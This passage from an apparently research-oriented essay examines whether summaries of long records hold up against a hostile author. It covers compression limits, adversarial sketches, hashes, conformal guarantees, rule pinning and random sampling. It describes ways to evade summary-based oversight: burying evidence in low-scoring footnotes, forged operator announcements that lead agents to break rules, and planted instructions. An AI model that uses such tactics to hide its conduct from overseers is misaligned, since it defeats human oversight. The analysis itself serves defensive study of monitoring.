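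One rival explanation is that fewer companies had restatements or declines to report after 2011, as the economy recovered from the financial crisis. That alone wouldn't explain why the change was larger at companies with more machine readers, or why it depended on which list a word was on. But download counts are an imperfect measure of machine reading, and human analysts could also have learned from the new list and influenced how companies wrote.

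The study supports the second premise in an easy case, since anyone could look up the words on the list. Nobody publishes a list of what a modern summarizer drops. BERT is a closer comparison because its judgments don't follow a simple list, though anyone could download it and test sentences on it. In both cases, the companies improved how software scored their tone. Cao and colleagues didn't test whether this kept any particular fact from investors.

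Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev withdrew *Bloated Disclosures* (2023), a study of AI summaries of company reports, in October 2025 after one of them tried to replicate its key results and could not. The paper had reported that ChatGPT's much shorter summaries explained stock market reactions better than the full documents did, which seemed to show that AI summaries could overcome padding. It had also linked padded reports to less efficient share prices and to larger gaps in what different investors knew. Because the paper was withdrawn, these findings don't count as evidence either way. It is still unknown whether padding hides bad news from a summarizer or only gives it more to discard.

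### The Columbia slide

Documents can obscure a danger even when their authors want readers to notice it. In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers assessed the damage while the shuttle was in orbit and presented their findings in slides. On February 1 the shuttle broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts.

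In the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report, published later that year, Edward Tufte, an expert on the visual presentation of information, analyzed one of the slides. According to the slide's title, test data indicated "conservatism", which suggested that the engineers' predictions erred on the safe side. According to the lines at the bottom, the flight conditions were far outside the range of the tests. The foam's volume, listed there as 1,920 cubic inches, was 640 times that of the 3-cubic-inch pieces used in testing.

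A manager then summarized the engineers' briefing orally for the team in charge of the mission. The board observed that findings lose their explanations and supporting information as they move up an organization. It could easily understand how a senior manager could read the slide without realizing that it concerned a threat to the astronauts' lives.

Much like a hostile author's work, the slide has a reassuring headline and puts the decisive qualification underneath in small type. But the engineers had been worried enough about the foam to ask for images of the wing, and managers turned them down. Investigating the engineers' motives would have revealed no attempt to hide anything, but a manager who asked how large the test pieces were would have learned how little the tests could show.

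## Can any short summary withstand a hostile author?

A better summarizer would lose less than the ones described so far, but some limits apply to every summarizer because there are only so many possible short summaries. Other results show that, for some questions, a very small record gives the right answer no matter who wrote the original.

### More records than summaries

Suppose an agent's log records 10,000 checks, each of which could pass or fail independently of the others. There are 2^10,000 possible logs, but a summary of *L* bits can take at most 2^*L* values. If *L* is below 10,000, there are more logs than summaries, so at least two logs that differ on some check must share a summary. An overseer who reads only that summary can't tell which log it describes. The same is true of any text that can carry *n* independent yes-or-no facts, whenever *n* exceeds *L*.

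The final summaries of OpenAI's book tree had at most 384 tokens. If a model picks each token from a vocabulary of about 50,000, a token can carry at most 15.6 bits, and the whole summary about 6,000. So no summary of that length could encode all 10,000 results. Readable English carries far less than this limit, because most sequences of tokens are nonsense. Even if the summarizer makes random choices, an overseer's chance of reconstructing all of a randomly chosen *n*-bit log from an *L*-bit summary is at most 2^(*L* − *n*).

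This argument shows that a short summary must omit some difference between records, but that difference could be trivial. For example, a one-bit summary is enough for an overseer who only wants to know whether every check passed. The argument also doesn't show that an author could find two records with the same summary, let alone two that differ in something worth hiding.

### Questions nobody knew to ask

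The limit is more serious if the overseer chooses the question after the summary is written. In the *indexing problem*, a summarizer receives *n* yes-or-no facts and writes a summary. Someone then picks one of the facts, and the overseer has to state it from the summary alone. *Quantum Random Access Codes with Shared Randomness* (2008) points out that the sender, here the summarizer, can't send only the bit that is needed, because they don't know which it will be.

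Ambainis, Nayak and colleagues, in *Dense Quantum Coding and a Lower Bound for 1-way Quantum Automata*, proved how long the summary must be. To give the right answer with probability *p*, whichever fact comes up, it needs

*L* ≥ (1 − *H*(*p*)) × *n*, where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

*H*(*p*) is the uncertainty that remains about a yes-or-no fact when your answer is right with probability *p*. It is one bit for a coin toss and zero for a certainty. *Quantum Proofs for Classical Theorems* (2009) explains the bound intuitively. Before reading the summary, the overseer has one bit of uncertainty about each fact. If they can answer correctly with probability *p* after reading it, at most *H*(*p*) remains, so the summary must have supplied at least 1 − *H*(*p*) bits about that fact. The facts are independent, so these amounts add up, and a summary of *L* bits can't supply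 more than *L* in total.

Being right two thirds of the time takes about 0.08 bits per fact, or 820 bits for the 10,000 checks. Being right 90% of the time takes 5,300 bits, and 99% takes 9,200, which is almost the whole log. Ambainis and colleagues also constructed encodings that come very close to the bound, so the bound can't be improved much.

An overseer can use a summary to answer any question about a record only if the summary's length is proportional to the record's. The final summary in a recursive tree stays about the same length however long the record is, so an overseer who wants to be able to ask anything can't rely on it for a long enough record, even if a perfect summarizer wrote it.

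Real records are more predictable than this. If only one check in 1,000 fails, the uncertainty per check is about 0.011 bits, so all 10,000 checks can be recorded in about 114 bits on average. The summarizer can list the ten or so failures and say that everything else passed. But a hostile author could produce thousands of failures, so that the list no longer fits and the summarizer has to choose which ones to include. The author risks attracting attention with so many failures, unless most of them look harmless.

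### Matches between distant chunks

In the earlier example, a manager pays company money to a relative's firm. One chunk of the company's records, from March, lists the firms the company paid. Another, from October, lists firms owned by managers' relatives. A model summarizes each chunk separately, and an auditor tries to tell from the two summaries whether any firm is on both lists. Computer scientists call this problem *set disjointness*.

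If the October chunk names just one firm, the auditor has to determine whether that firm is on the March list. Whoever summarized March didn't know which firm October would name, so this is the indexing problem again, with one yes-or-no fact for every firm the company might have paid. For the auditor to be right even two thirds of the time, the March summary needs 0.08 bits for each of those firms. A method that works for all October lists must also work for lists of one firm, so the general problem is no easier.

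Boyle, LaVigne and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Property-Preserving Hash Functions*, showed that a summary used to test whether two sets are disjoint can't be any shorter than the original if wrong answers must be vanishingly rare. They proved the same for comparing two numbers, where the reason is easier to see. If an auditor could use the summary to check whether a payment exceeded any given sum, they could find the exact amount by repeatedly halving the range, so the summary must contain that amount. Tolerating some imprecision allows a shorter summary. A payment of up to about $1 million takes 20 bits to record to the dollar, but about 9 if the auditor can accept errors when two amounts are within $1,000 of each other.

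The length limit hardly matters for short lists, because a summary can name all three firms that a chunk mentions. It matters when a 600-token chunk lists forty firms and its summary has room for five. The leaf summaries of the March and October chunks can then both be faithful, and each can seem complete to a reader of its own chunk, even though they omit the connection between the two. If the summarizer had received the October list before reading the March chunk, it could have passed up a single yes or no on whether they were connected.

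### Questions that merge exactly

A summary can answer some questions in very little space, provided someone chooses them before the summarizing starts. The table shows how a tree of summaries could answer four of them exactly.

| Question | What each leaf passes up | How a merge combines two records |
|---|---|---|
| How much was paid in total? | The chunk's total | Add the totals |
| What was the largest payment? | The chunk's largest payment | Keep the larger |
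| Did the agent email anyone outside the company? | Yes or no | Yes if either is yes |
| What was the average payment? | The total and the number of payments | Add both, and divide at the top |

These records hardly grow with the length of the original. A count of up to a million fits in 20 bits, and recording whether a count is odd or even takes only one bit. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) uses this example to show how much the required space depends on the question. The methods also use no randomness. Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues note in *A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms* (2020) that a non-random method that is correct on every input is automatically correct on inputs from an adversary.

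Adding up scores could even preserve content that is spread thinly across a text. In the earlier example of the novel, if every leaf had passed up a score for the wife's resentment, the merges would have added the forty small signs up to 80 points. But someone would have had to decide in advance to score resentment.

Similar questions can be much harder, such as how many different firms a text mentions. If one chunk mentions 40 firms and another mentions 50, together they mention between 50 and 90, depending on how many firms are in both. The total is 90 only if the chunks have no firm in common, so an exact count would also solve set disjointness.

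All of this depends on reading each chunk correctly. Suppose a model checks 200 chunks for outside emails and raises a false alarm on 1% of the clean ones. If the agent sent no such email, the final answer still has an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of wrongly being yes. If the agent sent one and the model misses it, the final answer may wrongly be no. With exact merging, which in practice means passing flags up unchanged, a hostile author can attack only the reading of the chunks. The author might describe the email in a way the model doesn't recognize, or split a forbidden act across two chunks so that neither shows it.

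### When the author can see the answers

Many useful statistics have no small exact record but have a small approximate one, called a *sketch*. A sketch's guarantee can hold for ordinary records yet fail against an author who adapts.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a company concentrates its payments on a few firms. One measure is to square the number of payments to each firm and add the results. A hundred payments to one firm give 10,000, while one payment to each of a hundred firms gives 100. Instead of keeping a counter for every firm, a program can randomly assign each firm +1 or −1 and keep one running sum, adding the firm's number at each payment. The square of this sum equals the measure on average, because the products of different firms' numbers cancel out. Averaging the squares of many such sums, called sketches, makes the estimate accurate, and sketches of separate chunks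 can be merged by adding them.

Now suppose whoever writes the record knows the assignments. They make 100 payments to a firm assigned +1 and 100 to a firm assigned −1. The sum is zero, so the estimate is zero, while the true value is 20,000. The usual proof of accuracy doesn't cover this case, because it assumes the record doesn't depend on the random numbers.

Keeping the numbers secret is not enough if the author can see the estimates. In *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?*, Hardt and Woodruff (2012) studied all sketches that multiply a list of *n* numbers by a fixed table of numbers, including the sketch above. They proved that an adversary who chooses each list after seeing earlier answers can find lists on which such a sketch fails, even if it only has to distinguish very small lists from very large ones. The number of queries needed grows only moderately with the sketch's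 size. The only exceptions are sketches nearly as long as the original list, and unlimited computing power for interpreting the sketch doesn't help.

Ben-Eliezer and colleagues got a more positive result for records that the author can only add to. In their model, an adversary adds one entry at a time and, after each, sees the program's updated answer to a question fixed at the start. They built small sketches that remain accurate for several such questions, including how many different items there are and which are most frequent.

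The method works because the answer seldom changes. A count of different firms can only rise, and it can grow by 10% only about 145 times between one and a million. The program keeps several independent sketches and publishes a rounded answer from one of them. When that answer has to change, the program switches to a fresh sketch, about which the adversary has learned nothing. The extra memory is modest because the number of sketches depends on how often the answer changes, not on how many entries arrive.

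If answers can change freely, each one may help the adversary. *Breaking the Quadratic Barrier* (2025) describes a general defense that keeps about √*t* copies of a sketch to withstand *t* adaptive queries, so 10,000 queries require about 100 copies. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) reports that robust sketches for add-only records now need almost no more memory than ordinary ones. When the author can also delete entries, commonly used sketches can't be both small and robust.

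Even random sampling can fail. Woodruff and Zhou describe how an adversary who adapts can make a sample contain only the smallest or only the largest items in a dataset, which badly distorts an estimate of the median. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues cite earlier work showing that somewhat larger samples are usually robust. An overseer can also keep secret which entries were sampled until the record is complete.

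These theorems don't apply directly to prose summaries. A language model doesn't multiply its input by a fixed table, so Hardt and Woodruff's result doesn't prove a model can be fooled. The positive results don't transfer easily either, because they assume the program receives each entry correctly labeled, while a model has to work out from the text which firm was paid and what for.

The importance of feedback probably does carry over. A company that can run an investor's summarizer on drafts of its annual report is in a similar position to Hardt and Woodruff's adversary, and so is an AI system whose training reward depends on summaries of its work. Woodruff and Zhou stress that any process that reuses earlier answers can gradually undermine a guarantee, even if nobody intends harm. The distinction between adding and deleting also matters in practice, because a log that an agent can only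 add to is easier to protect than one it can revise.

### Fingerprints of a text

The counting argument shows that some different texts must share a summary, but such texts may be impossible to find in practice. A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash, often 256 bits long. Many files share each hash, but if the function is well designed, nobody knows a feasible way to find two that do. An overseer who keeps a file's hash can therefore check later that nobody has altered the file.

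Boyle and colleagues asked what else such short strings could establish. A *property-preserving hash* lets someone determine a relationship between two texts from their hashes alone. In the strictest version, an adversary who knows the hash function still can't find two texts for which the answer is wrong. They proved that no short hash can meet this standard for disjointness or comparisons of size, but they built hashes that distinguish pairs of texts that differ in few positions from pairs that differ in many. One construction hashes many overlapping groups of positions. Similar texts match on most groups, while very different texts match on few. To disguise a large difference, the adversary would have to find different groups with the same hash, which is infeasible.

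Later work improved on this. *Robust Property-Preserving Hash Functions for Hamming Distance and More* (Fleischhacker and Simkin, 2020) handled an exact limit on the number of differing positions, with no gray area. *Property-Preserving Hash Functions from Standard Assumptions* (Fleischhacker, Larsen and Simkin, 2021) based the security of such hashes on more widely accepted assumptions and showed that their length was close to the minimum. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) uses such hashes for language-model text, but reports that when a fixed share of positions may differ, existing hashes shorten the text only by a constant factor. By comparison, OpenAI's book summaries were about 300 times shorter than the books.

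Secrecy can make the records needed for such checks much shorter. *Sketching in Adversarial Environments* (Mironov, Naor and Segev, 2011) studies two parties who separately condense their data into records and then compare them. One of its examples is detecting plagiarism, where the plagiarist chooses the documents. If the parties share random numbers that the adversary doesn't know, comparing 20-bit records misses a difference only about once in a million times. If the adversary knows everything they share and has unlimited computing power, the records must grow roughly with the square root of the amount of data, so a million items need at least about a thousand bits. Anthropic's decision not to publish its summarizer's instructions follows a similar logic, although no theorem covers that case.

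None of these hashes measures meaning. "The pump passed" and "The pump failed" differ by only a few letters, while adding one letter at the start of a page shifts every position after it. A hash can prove that an auditor opened the same file the model summarized, but not that the summary included what mattered.

### A guarantee for important sentences

*Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues, 2025) offers a guarantee for actual text. The method summarizes a document by deleting sentences and leaving the rest unchanged. A model scores each sentence's importance, and a program keeps the sentences that reach a threshold.

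The guarantee comes from how the program sets the threshold. It starts with *n* sample documents in which people or a program have marked the important sentences. The user chooses the share *β* of important sentences that a summary must keep and an acceptable failure rate *α*. For each sample, the program finds the highest threshold that would still keep a share *β* of the marked sentences. It sorts these thresholds from lowest to highest and uses the one in position *α*(*n* + 1), rounded down. With 100 samples and a failure rate of 10%, this is the tenth lowest. For a new document, the theorem states that

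1 − *α* ≤ P(the summary keeps at least a share *β* of the important sentences) < 1 − *α* + 1/(*n* + 1).

The proof is short. Like each sample, the new document has a highest threshold that would work for it. If the document resembles the samples, this value is equally likely to fall in any of the 101 places among theirs. The summary fails only if the value falls below the samples' tenth lowest, which has a probability of 10/101, or just under 10%. The guarantee holds even if the model's scores are bad, though bad scores lower the threshold and so make the summaries longer.

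Kuwahara and colleagues tested this on earnings calls, news articles, scientific papers and conversations with doctors and customers, and the results agreed with the theorem. But the summaries were long. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the scorer, the method removed only 14% to 49% of all sentences when it had to keep 80% of the important ones in 80% of documents. Having a model rewrite the remaining sentences made the text smoother, but the guarantee no longer applied. The rewritten summaries still met the target more often than summaries from a model that was simply told to keep a given share of the important information, which met it only 55% to 70% of the time.

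The theorem requires the new document and the samples to be *exchangeable*, which means that shuffling them would not change how likely the collection is. This is reasonable for an ordinary earnings call but not for a record written by a hostile author. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and the author has learned that the model gives footnotes about related companies a score of 0.1. The author can put the payment to the relative's firm in such a footnote, and the program will delete it every time. The theorem still holds, but it limits failures to 10% only for documents drawn in the same way as the samples, and this author always writes documents on which the method fails.

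An overseer could set the threshold using samples in which red-teamers had tried to hide things. This would probably lower the threshold and make the summaries longer. The guarantee would then cover authors who behave like the red-teamers, but not an author who found a better way to hide things. Applying the summarization method in a tree also multiplies the failures. If each of 200 chunks has a 10% chance of losing too much, an average of 20 will do so before any merges.

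### Rewarding sources for the truth

The other guarantee concerns incentives. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) considers a search engine that summarizes several web pages whose authors want to appear in the summary. The aim is to make honesty their best way of being included.

To score a page, the system first summarizes all the other pages and splits the result into single claims, so the page's author can't influence which claims the test will use. A model then determines whether each page supports, contradicts or doesn't address each claim. The page earns points for agreeing with other pages about the same claim, but loses points when its position on one claim matches another page's position on a different claim. Because of this penalty, a page that supports everything has an expected score of zero, since it matches other pages just as often on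 different claims as on the same claim. The system drops low-scoring pages and writes a new summary from the rest.

A page's informativeness is the probability that it supports a true claim minus the probability that it supports a false one. If half the claims are true and every page addresses all of them, a page's expected score is half the product of its own informativeness and the average informativeness of the other pages. If every page's informativeness is 0.8, an honest page scores 0.32. The score falls to 0.16 if the page's author reverses a quarter of its positions, and to zero if they reverse half. The main theorem is that, with a suitable cut-off and enough claims, honesty is at least as good as any other strategy, and strictly better than one that ignores the evidence.

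Each test question came with four reliable pages, one correct but very short page, and two bad pages, one of which contained planted instructions. The share of summaries with the right answer rose from 25% to 72% on one set of questions and from 16% to 77% on another. The method also gave scores near zero to a group of four pages that contradicted every claim, while scoring by majority vote rewarded them.

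The theorem assumes that the other pages are informative on average and that, given whether a claim is true, the pages' positions on it are independent of one another. Pages that copy one another violate the second assumption, as would logs from several copies of the same AI model if they all made the same mistakes. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that if ten sources support a claim and one equally credible source contradicts it, their method has no reason to favor the one. It would therefore have no reason to favor a lone honest witness among colluding agents unless the overseer had given that witness more weight in advance.

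The treatment of silence matters even more when the author is hostile. Jiang and colleagues assume that a page's failure to address a claim is a fixed feature, such as a result of its length or topic, rather than a choice, so their theorem doesn't cover an author who leaves out selected facts. The test claims also come from the other sources, so they would never include a fact known only to that author, and many records have no other source. The reward is wrong for this purpose too, because it relies on authors wanting to appear in the summary, and the manager who paid a relative's firm would be glad to have the ledger left out.

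## How can summaries be built so that less goes missing?

Software can protect a fact from a summarizer by storing it separately and copying it back word for word. Chen calls this *constraint pinning* and tried it with the agents that had broken company rules after compaction. The program running each agent kept the rules in a list that it never summarized. After every compaction, it inserted the list into the agent's context and checked that the rules were still there. Violations fell from 30% of runs to zero across all seven models. The list used about 47 tokens, less than half a percent of a 10,000-token history.

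Chen tested whether repeatedly giving an agent the same rule makes it too cautious. Three models were given tasks that the rules allowed, such as emailing a colleague or buying something under the spending limit. They completed 99% of these tasks when the rules were pinned and 90% when the rules appeared only in the full history.

Operators can sometimes get the same protection without pinning. Some agent software never compacts the *system message*, which holds the operator's instructions. Chen found that compaction did not increase violations of rules placed there. Rules in a user's message or a document don't have this protection. Keeping the oldest part of the history word for word also worked in Chen's tests, where the rule always came first. Hierarchical summarizing, the tested method closest to a summary tree, led to violations in 36% of runs.

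Chen also tested when pinning might fail. Adding 15 irrelevant rules to the list did no harm. The most damaging test was a false announcement, in the operator's name, that the pinned rules no longer applied. It appeared in the recent part of the history, which compaction leaves alone, and agents then broke the rules in 17% of runs. Labeling the list as impossible to override from within the conversation lowered this only to 10%. Genuine and forged updates both reach the model as text, so it can't reliably distinguish them. Chen concludes that a full solution needs a separate channel through which only the operator can change the rules.

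### Recognizing what to protect

Before a program can pin a rule, someone has to find the rule and write it in a form the program can quote. Wang and colleagues automated this step with a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, that reads each user message as it arrives. The model looks for instructions that would still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several turns later. It writes each one as a single sentence and adds it to a list, which the program attaches to the summary after compaction.

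The list contained 90% of the rules from chats, 94% from tool-using histories and 95% from research histories, while the summaries alone had kept 1% to 12% on average. A model choosing between two possible next steps picked the one that complied with the rule about 54% of the time with the summary alone and 93% to 96% of the time with the list attached. In the chats, telling the summarizer to keep the rules had saved at most 38% of them, so much of the improvement probably comes from using a separate reader that handles one short message at a time.

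The extractor did worst on rules about actions, such as a ban on sending emails. It caught 88% of these overall and 83% in chats, compared with 97% of preferences. Missing a ban on an action can do more damage than missing a preference about style.

All these tests involved rules from someone who wanted the agent to remember them. An overseer reading a hostile author's record has a harder problem, because the author wants the critical evidence dropped. Wang and colleagues' extractor reads only what users write, so text in documents and tool results can't interfere with it much, but it would also never find evidence of misconduct in the agent's own actions. A different extractor could read those actions, but it would have to recognize the evidence in text the hostile author wrote. For example, it could easily copy every payment to a firm on a known list, but it couldn't easily identify a suspicious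 payment to a relative's unlisted firm.

Pinning also reduces compression. If each of a book's 200 chunks sent 47 tokens to the top unchanged, the pinned text would total 9,400 tokens, about 24 times the length of the longest final summary in OpenAI's tree.

### Asking for the context

Lee and colleagues changed only the summarizer's instructions. In their ordinary prompt, they asked the model for the most important facts in a company report. In the revised prompt, they allowed the same number of bullet points but asked the model to include whatever a reader would need to interpret each one, such as a comparison, a caveat or an opposing signal. On filings, the share of flipped decisions fell from 31.5% to 21.2%. Rereading the full filing flips 7.0% of decisions, so the new instructions removed about two fifths of the flips above that baseline.

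On earnings calls, the flip rate fell only from 24.9% to 22.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Call transcripts are shorter than filings, and ordinary summaries already kept most of their context. The contrast between filings and calls was sharper when one of the AI investors chose among five stock outcomes instead of three. The revised instructions then cut flips on filings from 36.0% to 18.7% but left the rate on calls at 30.7%. So the instructions helped where ordinary summaries had been losing the kind of content the instructions were meant to preserve.

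Asking the summarizer for caveats should help with the bilge pump that passed its test at half the rated pressure. The summary will probably mention the test, and the request makes the summarizer more likely to mention the pressure too. It would help less with the payment to the manager's relative, because that payment doesn't qualify any other claim in the ledger. The instructions would catch it only if someone had thought to ask about dealings with relatives. A hostile author can also write many minor caveats, so that the summarizer has to choose which ones to include.

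### Comparing summaries by different models

Lee and colleagues also tried to catch errors by comparing two summaries of the same document. GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each wrote one, using the revised instructions. An AI agent then looked for claims or omissions that differed between the two, searched the source for the relevant terms, and read a short extract around each match. It selected the summary it judged the source supported better.

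This brought flips on filings down to 19.5%, but the further improvement over the revised instructions alone was small enough to be chance. The evidence that checking helps is stronger for earnings calls. Given the same two summaries, choosing between them at random produced a flip rate of 22.2%, while choosing by checking against the source produced 18.5%. On filings, the rates were 22.3% and 20.3%, a difference that could be chance. Processing the 300 filings this way cost $9.07, compared with $6.69 for ordinary summaries.

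In the commercial forecasting product, the correlation between predicted and actual stock returns was 8.3% higher with these summaries than with the full documents. This suggests that a good summary can remove distractions as well as useful facts, so not every flip is a mistake.

The comparison can't reveal an omission that both models make. If neither summary mentions the payment to the relative's firm, the agent sees no discrepancy and has no reason to search for the payment. Suppose each model omits 30% of the important facts. If they omit them independently, both miss 9% of the facts and exactly one misses 42%, so most omissions produce a discrepancy. If they omit the same facts, the comparison catches none of the omissions. Real models are somewhere in between, and Trienes and colleagues found that models from different developers have broadly similar preferences, which is a bad sign.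 A hostile author would also choose the kind of content that most models drop, so adding models would help less against that author than on ordinary records.

The agent can't repair an omission even when it notices one. In early experiments, agents that edited the summaries tended to damage the context in them, so Lee and colleagues let the agent only choose between two summaries. If one summary leaves out a lawsuit and the other leaves out a lost customer, the chosen summary will still lack one of them.

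### Giving merges the original text

Ou and Lapata's *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) tested merging summaries together with passages from the source. The texts were 151 sets of court documents and 194 recent books, all longer than 100,000 tokens. Two Llama 3.1 models summarized them in chunks of 8,000 tokens. For each chunk, the system selected original passages about as long as the summary and passed both to the next merge. Higher merges selected from those passages, so the passages kept their original wording at every level.

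Ou and Lapata selected passages from the source text by using a small model trained to pick key sentences, searching with the summary as the query, or having the summarizer cite its sources. Adding these passages to the summaries worked better than replacing the summaries with them, especially when the small model picked the sentences. For books, they scored how well the facts in each summary matched those in an expert's summary. With the larger Llama model, this score rose from 42.2 for plain merging to 45.6.

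Replacing the summaries with cited passages raised an automatic score for consistency with the book's text from 57.8 to 78.4, but lowered the match with the expert's facts from 42.2 to 21.8. The passages used up their length describing single events, and the resulting summaries often included casual dialogue or descriptions of scenes. A check that only compared the summaries' sentences with the book would have favored this method, even though its summaries were much less complete.

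Ou and Lapata also checked the summaries of one novel by hand. The book fully supported 72.7% of the claims when selected sentences accompanied the summaries, 59.1% with plain merging and 48.8% when the sentences replaced the summaries. One novel is a very small sample, but the three methods ranked in the same order as in the comparison with expert summaries.

Source passages should help a merge correct a distortion, such as the dance in *Pride and Prejudice* that became a marriage proposal. They are less likely to restore what the leaf summary omitted, because all three ways of selecting passages favor what the summary already covers. A search based on the summary won't target a missing fact, and citations lead only to the sources of sentences the model wrote. The sentence picker was trained on summaries written by a Llama model, so it would probably also pass over a payment that the summarizer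 had left out as routine.

### Moving the chunk boundaries

Wu and colleagues' program already placed chunk boundaries partly at random, though not as a defense. Chunk size also affects summaries. In *NexusSum* (2025), a quality score for book summaries was 67.2 with chunks of 300 words, 62.3 with 4,000 words and 50.5 with the largest chunks tested. But for television transcripts, the largest chunks gave the best summaries.

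Random boundaries could stop an author from relying on a particular cut. If chunks are 600 tokens long and start at a random point, a boundary falls inside a given 60-token passage about 10% of the time. Two independent splits would both cut the passage only 1% of the time. Random splits also sometimes put separate facts in the same chunk. Two short facts 300 tokens apart share a chunk about half the time, so with three independent splits they have an 88% chance of sharing one at least once.

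Moving the chunk boundaries can't put facts 2,000 tokens apart into the same 600-token chunk, and it does little for a passage that would look minor in any chunk. The wife's forty small signs of resentment are too far apart for a slightly different split to put many of them in the same chunk.

No published study appears to have tested random chunk boundaries as a defense against an author trying to keep content out of a summary. The nearest evidence comes from work on other problems. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes SmoothLLM, a defense that randomly changes several copies of a prompt and combines the model's answers. This works because certain planted strings tend to fail when a few characters change. An accurate but dull ledger entry doesn't depend on exact characters in this way. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) describes planted text designed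 to keep its effect when chunk boundaries shift, so random boundaries may not stop an author who prepares for them.

Overlapping chunks are a more dependable way to keep passages whole. *LLMs for LLMs* (2025) split legal documents into chunks and added an extra chunk for each pair of neighbors, containing the end of one and the beginning of the next. This significantly reduced the loss of context at boundaries but required more processing. If each extra chunk covers half of each neighbor, every passage up to half a chunk long appears whole in at least one chunk, even if the text's author knows where the boundaries are. This almost doubles the number of leaf summaries.

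### Training on altered text

A summarizer can also learn to give similar summaries of texts that differ only in unimportant ways. Chen, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Robustness of Summarization Systems with Dual Augmentation*, showed that changing a single word could easily lead the models of the time into error. In one news item, President Obama asked voters to support the government's economic policies. When the researchers changed "government" to "party", the model wrote that Obama was urging voters to back Republican policies.

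The team trained a model on ordinary news texts and on versions with typos and substituted words. They then tested it on news articles after changing about 5% of the tokens. Its summaries scored 42.2 out of 100 for word overlap with human-written ones, compared with 37.5 for the best earlier model. The team acknowledged that they had studied only changes to words, not to sentences or whole documents.

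To reduce bias, Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues (2025), in *AdvSumm*, trained summarization models to withstand small changes to the numbers that represent a text. At each training step, they calculated which small change would most damage the summary, made that change, and trained the model to produce the correct summary anyway. One test used biographical articles in which the names suggested a different nationality from the one stated. BART, an older summarization model, reported a wrong nationality in 5.6% of its summaries before this training and 1.8% after it. Flan-T5 had made the mistake in under 1% of summaries and hardly improved.

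The training also reduced emotionally charged wording in summaries of political news, but it lowered word overlap with human-written summaries. BART's overlap on news fell from 43.5 to 40.0, and Flan-T5's overlap on political news fell from 44.8 to 14.5 with the strongest alterations tested. One summary from the retrained system included the claim, absent from its source, that a gunman at a Texas church had wounded three people.

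These projects made summaries less sensitive to spelling, synonyms, names and political slant. Neither tested whether a summary would keep a fact that the author had tried to make look unimportant. Developers could train a model on pairs of records that state the same fact, prominently in one and obscurely in the other, and reward it for including the fact in both summaries. The model would probably get better at catching the kinds of obscurity in the training pairs, but a hostile author could look for a kind they didn't cover.

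### When chunks disagree

Merges need a way to handle disagreement among leaf summaries, however good those summaries are. Suppose a model classifies each of a record's 200 chunks by whether it contains evidence of fraud. Under a majority rule, the final summary reports fraud only if more than half of the chunks are classified as containing evidence of it. This prevents a hostile author from deciding the result by corrupting a single chunk, for instance with planted instructions, but it also means the summary misses fraud when only one chunk contains the evidence.

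If merges pass up every warning instead, the real one reaches the overseer, but so do the false ones. As in the earlier example of outside emails, a 1% false-alarm rate with independent errors produces an average of two false alarms per clean record, and at least one in 87% of clean records. An overseer who gets warnings about nearly every record may stop taking them seriously. A hostile author could encourage this by making harmless entries look suspicious.

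A threshold between these extremes doesn't resolve the conflict. If the final summary reports fraud only when at least five chunks raise a warning, the share of clean records wrongly reported falls to about 5%. But a record with one true warning then also needs four false alarms to reach the threshold, which happens only 14% of the time.

Voting works better among several readings of the same chunk. Suppose three models read every chunk, and a warning goes up only if at least two raise it. If their errors are independent, a 1% false-alarm rate per chunk falls to 0.03%, and the chance of any false alarm among 200 chunks from 87% to about 6%. If each model recognizes real evidence 80% of the time, at least two will recognize it 90% of the time. Voting helps less if the models make similar mistakes.

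The vote catches less than a single model would when the author has disguised the evidence well. If each model recognizes the evidence only 30% of the time, at least two of the three will recognize it only 22% of the time. Passing a warning up whenever any one of the three raises it would catch the evidence 66% of the time, but would produce an average of six false alarms per record.

The better rule therefore depends on how much effort it takes to check a warning. When one model reads each chunk, an average record contains two false alarms, which together point to about 1,200 tokens of original text, or 1% of a 120,000-token book.

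## When does the overseer have to return to the original text?

An overseer can check a warning or a citation in minutes if it names the chunk it came from. Suppose the final summary lists a ship's pumping equipment as working and cites the log entry on the bilge pump. An overseer who opens that entry will learn that the pump passed its test at only half the rated pressure. Following citations therefore catches lost qualifiers as well as unsupported claims, if the qualifier is close to the cited passage.

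An auditor could follow every citation in a summary, find them all correct, and still miss a payment to a manager's relative that the summary left out.

Anthropic's reviewers have good reason to read a random sample of interactions along with the cited ones, as Sumers and colleagues described. The summarizer picks the citations, so they could support a mistaken picture of the user. For example, five cited clicks might look like advertising fraud when the other 295 show a developer testing a website. A random sample shows whether the cited interactions are typical, and it may reveal harm that the summary left out.

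But this check missed users whose summaries looked innocent. Sumers and colleagues note that having people read traffic that no classifier has flagged raises privacy concerns and is impractical at the scale of modern AI services. Privacy is a smaller obstacle when the record comes from a company's own AI agents.

### What a random sample finds

Suppose an overseer reads 20 of a record's 200 chunks, chosen at random. If the author hid one passage in one chunk, the sample includes it 10% of the time. If ten chunks each contain a passage that would give the author away, the chance of missing all ten is

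(180/200) × (179/199) × … × (171/191) ≈ 0.34,

so the overseer draws at least one of them 66% of the time. Raising that to 95% takes 51 chunks. For a single passage, it takes 190 chunks, or nearly the whole record.

The main advantage of sampling over summarizing is that dull writing doesn't make a passage less likely to be selected. It can still make the overseer less likely to notice the passage when reading the sample. If the overseer recognizes only half of the relevant passages in the sample, the chance of catching the author falls to 5% when the text contains one such passage and about 40% when it contains ten.

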